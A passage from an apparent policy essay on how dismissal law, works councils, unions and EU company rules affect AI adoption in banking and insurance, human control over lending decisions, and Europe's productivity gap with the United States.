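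Human review can also be ineffective. In an experiment described by the European Commission, 1,411 personnel and banking professionals in Italy and Germany were as likely to follow a discriminatory AI as one designed to be fair. According to the EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), they often put their company's interests ahead of fairness. The EU's data protection supervisor, EDPS (2025), similarly warns that merely including a person is unlikely to prevent wrongful outcomes.

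Employers can improve how workers oversee AI. Arizona State University's *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026) reports a field experiment in which loan officers made more accurate and fairer decisions when encouraged to question the AI. *My Advisor, Her AI and Me* (2025), a study at a large European savings bank, found no support for the fear that bankers with the final say would override AI investment advice inefficiently.

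The lending evidence shows that people in these posts can exercise real control, but this depends on their time, their information and what the employer rewards. Labor institutions can secure some of these conditions, for instance through a works agreement that hides officers' rejection rates from their managers. New America's *How Labor Unions Are Navigating AI* points out that union representatives can also raise concerns about AI without exposing individual workers to retaliation.

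None of these studies followed the same officers for ten years, so the claim that officers would lose the ability to judge still rests mostly on argument. The claim is plausible, since people tend to get worse at what they stop practicing. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) suggests that the problem could begin well before AI replaces anyone, because teams of people and AI may outcompete people working alone even if the human members have stopped applying their own values and judgment. The bank would still employ loan officers, but its loans would increasingly reflect the AI's priorities.

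### Insiders and newcomers

At the bank with strong institutions, every remaining officer learned the job before the AI arrived, but the bank has trained no successors. At the same rate of departure, 19 officers would be left after 20 years, and probably fewer because of retirement. Job protection alone can therefore preserve human judgment for about one generation.

A company can bring people back after more than two years of full automation, as the Chinese lender did with new officers rather than its former ones. That should be easier while other banks still train people. If every bank stopped training them at about the same time, none could hire experienced officers from a rival.

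Much of the burden of protecting insiders also falls on newcomers. If the first bank had kept 100 officers, normal turnover would have created 80 openings in ten years. Instead, the bank hires no new officers. The second bank treats its existing staff far worse but hires about 35 newcomers, though they may have to compete with the people it dismissed.

*The Intelligence Curse* predicts that automation will generally begin with hiring freezes and then move up the ranks in waves of layoffs. The evidence for hiring freezes is strongest for robots. German plants with works councils kept more of their workers and hired fewer new ones as they automated. The evidence is weaker for AI. Danish workplaces that encouraged chatbot use hired as many beginners as others did, and no study has yet compared how firms hire young people under strict and lenient dismissal laws as they hand decisions to AI.

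A hiring freeze could also weaken the institutions. Only employees elect a works council, so young people who never get hired have no vote in it and little reason to defend it. The bank could avoid this by keeping a few training posts in which beginners decide some loans before they see the AI's recommendation. Dismissal law gives the bank no reason to keep these posts, but a union could ask for them.

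### Lenders with nobody to protect

A new online lender with 40 employees never had loan officers, so dismissal law does not slow its use of AI. In Germany, it would also be too small for worker seats on its board. Suppose such lenders receive half of all loan applications and automate every decision, while officers at the older banks still decide 60% of the applications there. People would decide only 30% of all applications, even though the older banks had kept their staff.

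How fast these lenders grow depends partly on the cost of human control. A loss of 0.5%, the average at the Chinese lender, comes to 200 euros on a loan of 40,000 euros. If the bank earns a margin of 2%, or 800 euros, it loses a quarter of that margin before paying the loan officer. A bank could survive this if its officers brought in more customers, as the Chinese company hoped. On standard loans that need little judgment, it would struggle against a cheaper rival. Kulveit and colleagues' claim that competition puts lenders with human oversight at a disadvantage is therefore probably right for only some kinds of lending.

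Rules for a whole industry reduce this disadvantage. American Compass argues that without them, unionized companies avoid bargaining over technology for fear of falling behind. According to The Regulatory Review, the legal scholar Cynthia Estlund proposes that American states write rules for each sector and involve workers in writing them. Such rules could cover small lenders as well as large banks.

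### Which institutions protect control

For *The Fair Lending Model*, Black and Bogen (2026) interviewed 35 people involved in checking American lending for discrimination. They found that government examinations were the main reason lenders did compliance work, although how carefully firms test their models varies widely. A bank with weak labor institutions can therefore face stronger outside control over its lending AI than over how it treats its staff.

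People also still make some accounting decisions. American banks use AI for routine work on loan files but typically not to decide how much to set aside for bad loans, according to an adviser quoted in Thomson Reuters' *Banks are using AI to review loans* (2026).

| Institution | Jobs | Control over lending | Basis for the claim about control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Costly dismissal | Keeps current officers employed longer | Helps only if the bank lets them decide | Argument |
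| Works council | Helps current staff stay and retrain | Can make it safer to overrule AI, but has no veto over automating credit | Law and argument |
| Worker seats on the board | Unclear for AI | A voice in strategy, usually without a majority | Law and argument |
| Flexicurity | Protects income between jobs | No direct effect | Argument |
| Rules requiring a human decision | Keep some reviewers | Real if reviewers have time and information | Experiments and loan records |
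| Bank supervision | Little effect | Can force a bank to test and change its AI | Interviews |

The institutions that do most to protect jobs are thus mostly different from those that do most to preserve human control. A bank might replace its 100 loan officers with five specialists and still satisfy its examiners. Some human control over lending would remain, but only a few experts and officials would hold it, and 95 of the officers would have lost their part in it.

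### Bargaining while labor still counts

In the first year, a strike by the loan officers stops 1,000 decisions a day at either bank. By the tenth year, the AI can keep making decisions during a strike. The officers at the first bank may still have their jobs and pay, but they have lost most of their power to win anything new. Estlund's argument that automation has already weakened American workers' bargaining power gives this step some support. How far bargaining power will fall depends on how much work still needs people.

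Income support does not replace that power. *What is Work For?* (2026) asks why workers displaced by technology drift toward populist parties even where the state compensates them, and suggests that status and purpose may matter as well as income. Flexicurity would help a dismissed loan officer pay the rent and find other work, but it would not give them a say in who gets a loan. IPPR's *Strike while AI is hot* proposes adding such a say by combining flexicurity with a levy that funds training and worker representation, and with benefits that people keep when they change jobs.

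Other proposals would give people leverage that does not depend on their labor. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) suggests giving each citizen a key to a share of the country's computing power, so that only that person could activate the share or lease it out. People could then withhold computing power much as workers now withhold their labor. The idea is untested, and it works only if the state keeps honoring the keys after it no longer needs the people who hold them.

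Delay helps if people use it to secure such rights. *Position* (2026), a paper on taxing AI use, argues that governments must pass such taxes before they lose the incentive to look after their citizens. Kulveit and colleagues expect limits on AI to be mostly stopgaps, partly because companies will evade them and countries without them may grow richer, but think these limits could still be important steps toward something better.

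Like Hyundai's workers, the loan officers have the most bargaining power before the machines work well. They could threaten to strike for a permanent rule that a person interviews every applicant the AI would reject, and for a few training posts each year so that someone can still conduct those interviews in 2050. If they accept a promise of no dismissals instead, they keep their own jobs, but the bank's control over lending passes to the AI as they retire.

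## What slower adoption means for competition between countries

If loan officers win a rule that a person must interview every rejected applicant, their bank bears a cost that banks abroad may not. Governments face the same trade-off, since rules that delay AI could leave a country poorer or weaker than its rivals. So far the economic loss from labor rules seems small, at less than half a percent of output. That loss would rise quickly if AI began to add much more to growth.

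### What AI saves so far

Bick and colleagues asked workers who had used generative AI in the previous week how many extra hours they would have needed without it. They counted "less than 1 hour" as zero and "more than 4 hours" as five, then divided by the hours each person had worked. American users saved 6.1% of their working time on average. Since 37.1% of American workers had used AI that week, the saving across all workers was 2.3%.

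The same calculation gives 1.8% for Britain, 1.0% for France and an average of 1.4% for the six European countries. If people use all the saved time productively, AI has raised productivity in the United States by 0.5 to 1.3 percentage points more than in these countries. Users save similar amounts of time in each country, so most of the gap comes from differences in how many people use AI. But these figures rely on workers' own estimates of the time they save, and workers don't always use that time to produce more.

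Aldasoro, Gambacorta and colleagues (2026), in *AI adoption, productivity and employment*, measured output directly in more than 12,000 firms in the EU and the United States and found that adopting AI raises a European firm's output per worker by 4%. Productive firms are more likely to adopt AI, so comparing adopters with other firms would not isolate this effect. The researchers therefore matched European firms with similar American ones and used the American firms' adoption rate to predict AI use in Europe.

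If half of the American firms that resemble a Dutch machine maker use AI, but only a tenth of those that resemble a Dutch hotel do, the machine maker is more exposed to AI for reasons unrelated to how well it is managed. The method relies on the assumption that American adoption is related to European productivity only through AI. This could be wrong if American firms adopt AI most in lines of business where productivity was already rising.

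Firms that adopted AI did not employ fewer people in the short run, and they paid higher wages. Aldasoro and colleagues attribute the productivity gain to capital deepening, meaning each worker had more equipment and software. Medium-sized and large firms gained the most.

Neither study isolates the effect of labor law. The gap in time savings reflects all the differences between the countries, including management and the mix of industries. The study of firms deliberately excludes the influence of European law by predicting adoption from American firms. It shows the value of AI to firms that adopt it, regardless of why other firms waited.

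### A rough price for labor rules

Combining these results with the earlier evidence on adoption gives a rough estimate of lost output. In Canton's comparison, a firm was 9.5 percentage points less likely to use AI if its country's rules on collective dismissal were one point stricter. If the law caused that entire difference and adoption raises productivity by 4%, the stricter country loses about 0.4% of its output. The loss would be zero if the law caused none of the difference, which remains possible given the similar result for digital security.

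The time savings lead to a similar conclusion. Only about 3 points of the 11-point gap in workers' AI use seemed specific to the workplace. The average gap in time savings is 0.9 points, and the same fraction of that is about 0.25% of working time, some of which is due to poor management. The true effect of labor rules could be somewhat larger, because large firms gain most from AI and strict dismissal law seems to hold them back most.

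Industry statistics suggest a much bigger effect. In the United States, industries where 10 percentage points more workers use AI had about 3.7 points more productivity growth between 2019 and 2025, relative to their earlier trends. Bick and colleagues calculate that a difference of this kind would put the United States 4.1 points further ahead of Europe. But if AI alone were responsible, the average user would have become 37% more productive, while users report saving about 6% of their time. Most of the difference between industries probably has other causes, and Bick and colleagues do not present the relationship as causal.

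How far a country falls behind by adopting AI later also depends on how fast AI makes the leading country grow. The table shows the lead the leader would have over a country that follows the same path later.

| AI's addition to yearly productivity growth | 10 months behind | 2 years behind | 4 years behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.4% | 1% | 2% |
| 3% | 2.5% | 6% | 13% |
| 10% | 8% | 21% | 46% |

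In the top row, even a four-year delay costs no more than a mild recession, and many voters might accept that in return for secure jobs. In the bottom row, a two-year delay would leave the country about a sixth poorer than it could have been.

### Spreading AI or leading it

A productivity gap could also determine which country becomes more powerful. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) that a country gains more from widely using a general-purpose technology, such as electricity or computers, than from inventing it. The country that spreads such a technology furthest becomes more productive across its economy, and it can use the added wealth to build military strength.

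Germany led the world in chemicals in the late 19th century, but the United States overtook Britain as the leading economy. Ding credits the spread of machine tools and interchangeable parts through many American industries. In the 1980s, Japan pulled ahead in memory chips and consumer electronics, and many Americans expected it to overtake the United States. Ding argues that it didn't because computers spread more widely through the American economy. Both times, the United States had trained many ordinary engineers, which mattered more than having the best scientists.

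If Ding is right, slow adoption by German insurers and machine makers should worry the German government more than the lack of a leading AI company. But he recommends education rather than easier dismissal. That fits the evidence that training and management matter for AI use, and a government could follow his advice without changing job protection. His theory rests on very few cases, though, and in each one the United States won, it had a huge domestic market that would have helped it regardless of what its engineers knew.

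Others think AI will not follow this pattern because it could help build its own successors. In *Situational Awareness* (2024), the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner argued that AI would soon automate AI research, and that a lead of even a few months could then be militarily decisive. On this view, control of the most advanced models and the chips that run them matters most. A country with one strong model and enough computing power may be able to find the flaws in an enemy's software without millions of trained users.

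Which view is right depends largely on whether the AI research loop can keep accelerating by itself. At roughly 0.6 of the strength that would require, the loop still depends on outside money, and wide use of AI is the most lasting source of that money. Ding's argument holds up fairly well under those conditions. If the loop became self-sustaining, dismissal law in ordinary firms would hardly affect the balance of power, unless it had kept a country from having AI companies at all.

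### Europe's dispute over dismissal

That last possibility dominates the European debate. In 2024 Mario Draghi, a former Italian prime minister and former head of the European Central Bank, delivered a report on competitiveness to the European Commission. He blamed much of Europe's productivity gap on its weak technology sector and called for far more investment and fewer obstacles to growing companies. He wanted Europe to catch up without the drawbacks of the American social model, and making it easier to dismiss workers was not among his main proposals.

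In November 2025, Science|Business, a news service on research policy, reported that the European Commission's head of research, Marc Lemaître, had raised restructuring costs as a possible reason why Europe avoids disruptive innovation. Pascal Lamy, a former head of the World Trade Organization, made the same point two days later, citing Coatanlem and Coste.

Pieter Garicano gives the fullest popular version of the argument in Works in Progress' *Why Europe doesn't have a Tesla* (2026). He argues that Europe differs from the United States in how much it costs to end a failed project. Americans are ten times as likely as Germans to lose their jobs in a given year. He doesn't think high taxes, expensive housing or burdensome procedures explain the gap, because California has all three and still produced Tesla and the robotaxi company Waymo. He also rules out a lack of research money, since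 only seven companies in the world spend more on research than Volkswagen.

The comparison with California weakens some rival explanations but not others, such as venture capital, a single national market and a dense cluster of experienced engineers. Garicano's claim that layoffs cost four times as much in Germany also comes from Coatanlem and Coste, so his essay does not independently support their theory. The essay is also about who builds robotaxis, not how soon a German taxi firm buys them.

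Coatanlem and Coste would loosen dismissal law only for high earners, for instance the top tenth, which would leave most workers' protection unchanged. They argue that large restructuring plans at innovative companies mostly affect highly qualified people who are rarely unemployed for long.

The proposal would help Europe invent AI products more than it would help ordinary firms use them, which is the opposite of what Ding recommends. If a German company hires 50 well-paid engineers to develop an AI service and the service fails, dismissing them costs about 129 annual salaries at German restructuring costs, compared with 29 at American ones. The reform could therefore make the company much more willing to try. But an insurer that wants to replace 200 claims handlers would save nothing, because claims handlers are not in the top tenth of earners.

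AI already does much of a programmer's work, and programmers are among the people who would lose protection under the proposal. A reform meant to encourage risky projects could therefore also make it cheaper to replace the staff of successful ones.

Trade unions reject the diagnosis. European Trade Union Confederation head Esther Lynch says innovation is strongest where collective bargaining is robust, according to AK Europa's *EU Inc puts pressure on workers’ rights*. Denmark and Sweden fit this claim, but the United States, which has weak unions and most of the leading AI companies, does not. Denmark also combines strong unions with cheap dismissal, so it is better evidence for bargaining than for strict dismissal law. Science|Business reports that some earlier studies found that protection against unfair dismissal can encourage innovation, possibly because secure employees take more risks.

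### The stalled European company

The current dispute is over EU Inc, a company form that the Commission proposed on 18 March 2026. People call it the 28th regime because businesses could choose it instead of any of the 27 national systems. It grew partly out of Draghi's report, according to ERA Portal Austria (2026), and would give growing companies one set of corporate rules across the EU.

Lamy had suggested using the 28th regime to deal with restructuring costs, but the Commission did not do so. National employment and social laws would apply to an EU Inc as they do to any other company, according to RegFollower, a tax and regulation news service.

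Unions doubt that this promise will hold. Companies of any size could register in one country and employ people in another, and industriAll Europe, a federation of industrial unions, warns that the law of the country of registration might then cover the workers. This is unlikely for dismissal, because existing EU rules generally guarantee employees the protection of the country where they usually work. An EU Inc registered in Denmark would still have to follow German dismissal law for its employees in Munich.

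Worker seats on the board are more exposed, because the German law on them applies to companies with a German legal form. Mondaq's *How would the European Commission’s draft proposal for the EU Inc affect* concludes that companies newly founded as an EU Inc could avoid these seats, while existing companies that convert to one would have to keep them. A new online lender that grew to 600 employees might then never have a worker on its board. Workers could lose this say in company decisions, but the lender would probably not adopt AI much faster, since worker directors did not reduce investment in the German companies that Jäger and colleagues studied.

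Social Europe's *EU Inc Is a Deregulation Tool in Disguise* (2026) objects that easier registration does not solve young companies' main problem, which is surviving until they earn enough money. In January 2026, before the proposal came out, the European Parliament backed a report warning that employers could use such a regime to undermine labor law and worker representation on boards, according to ETUC's *European Parliament recognises risks of 28th Company Regime*.

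National governments adopted their negotiating position on EU Inc on 23 October 2026, as the Council of the EU's *EU Inc* (2026) announced. Parliament was due to adopt its own position that month, but Euronews' *EU Inc* (2026) reported on 28 October that the plan had stalled there over workers' rights. Lawmakers could not agree on how to close the loopholes that unions see in the text, according to Euronews' *What worker guarantees do unions demand to unblock EU Inc?* (2026).

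### Does competition weaken protection?

In theory, countries could undercut one another. If one makes dismissal cheaper and attracts investment, its neighbors have a reason to follow, even if every country would have preferred to keep its existing rules.

There is little sign yet that countries are weakening labor protections to compete on AI. Chinese courts have upheld job protection against AI even as the government pushes for rapid adoption. In October 2025, the EU strengthened the rules on European works councils, which represent employees of multinational companies. Companies must now inform and consult these councils about decisions that substantially affect workers in more than one member country, as Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively approves new operating rules for European works councils* (2025) reports. Britain moved slightly the other way in October 2026, when it postponed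 new limits on dismissing people and rehiring them on worse terms until March 2027, according to the labor news service Mind. The delay may have nothing to do with AI.

Delay has reduced output only slightly so far, which could explain the lack of pressure. Few governments would fight their unions over a few tenths of a percent of output. A gap of 10% or 20% would be much harder to ignore, so the current lack of pressure is weak evidence of what countries would do if they faced the gaps in the lower rows of the table.

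Companies can respond sooner than governments by moving work to other countries. Moving existing jobs doesn't avoid dismissal costs, because a German insurer that hands its claims to an American AI provider still has to pay its 200 claims handlers to leave. The incentive to move is stronger for new work. By Saint-Paul's formula, if a new AI service has a one-in-five chance of closing each year, dismissal costs add 52% to its wage bill in Germany but only about 6% in Denmark. A company could keep its German staff and open every new site in another country, and the shift would not show up in layoffs or changes in the law.

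Some work can't easily move abroad. A bank needs permission to lend in Germany wherever its computers are, and someone has to inspect a flooded house in person. In such businesses, work is more likely to move to new domestic firms that never employed the workers whose jobs are protected. The country may then lose little productivity, even though its older firms lose customers.

### What a late adopter can gain

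Waiting to adopt AI can save a company money if prices fall. Suppose an insurer can buy a claims system for 10 million euros today or an equally good one for 5 million next year. Waiting leaves the insurer a million better off if the system would save 4 million in its first year, but a million worse off if it would save 6 million.

Firms that adopt AI later can also learn from others' mistakes, which is especially useful where dismissing workers is expensive. If the AI handles difficult claims badly, a German insurer that dismissed its claims handlers will have spent more than four times as much on the mistake as an American one. Competitors of the Chinese lender that brought back loan officers could learn from its mistake without paying for it. But they would learn less about how to connect AI to their own records, which takes practice.

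Late adopters should eventually catch up if they benefit from waiting, but the evidence that they do is mixed. The standard deviation of firms' AI use across European countries rose from 4.9 to 10.0 percentage points between 2021 and 2025, which Bick and colleagues describe as early leaders pulling ahead. Average use in the EU grew proportionally more, from 8% to 20%, so the differences between countries shrank relative to the average.

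Between mid-2025 and early 2026, the share of workers using generative AI rose by 3.6 percentage points in the United States but by only 0.1 to 1.1 points in Germany, France and Italy, which adopted it later. If these countries were following the American S-curve with a constant delay, they would have gained about 3 points. Each country's change has a margin of error of about two points, but all three fell short, which suggests the delay is getting longer.

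Delay might also preserve public consent. If mass layoffs turned voters against AI, a government might ban some uses, and a country that had rushed would fall behind one that had gone slowly. To justify a two-year delay on this ground alone, a five-year ban would have to be at least 40% likely, because a lower risk would lose less than two years on average. Consent can also come without delay, as it did when the West Coast dockworkers accepted machines in return for an income guarantee.
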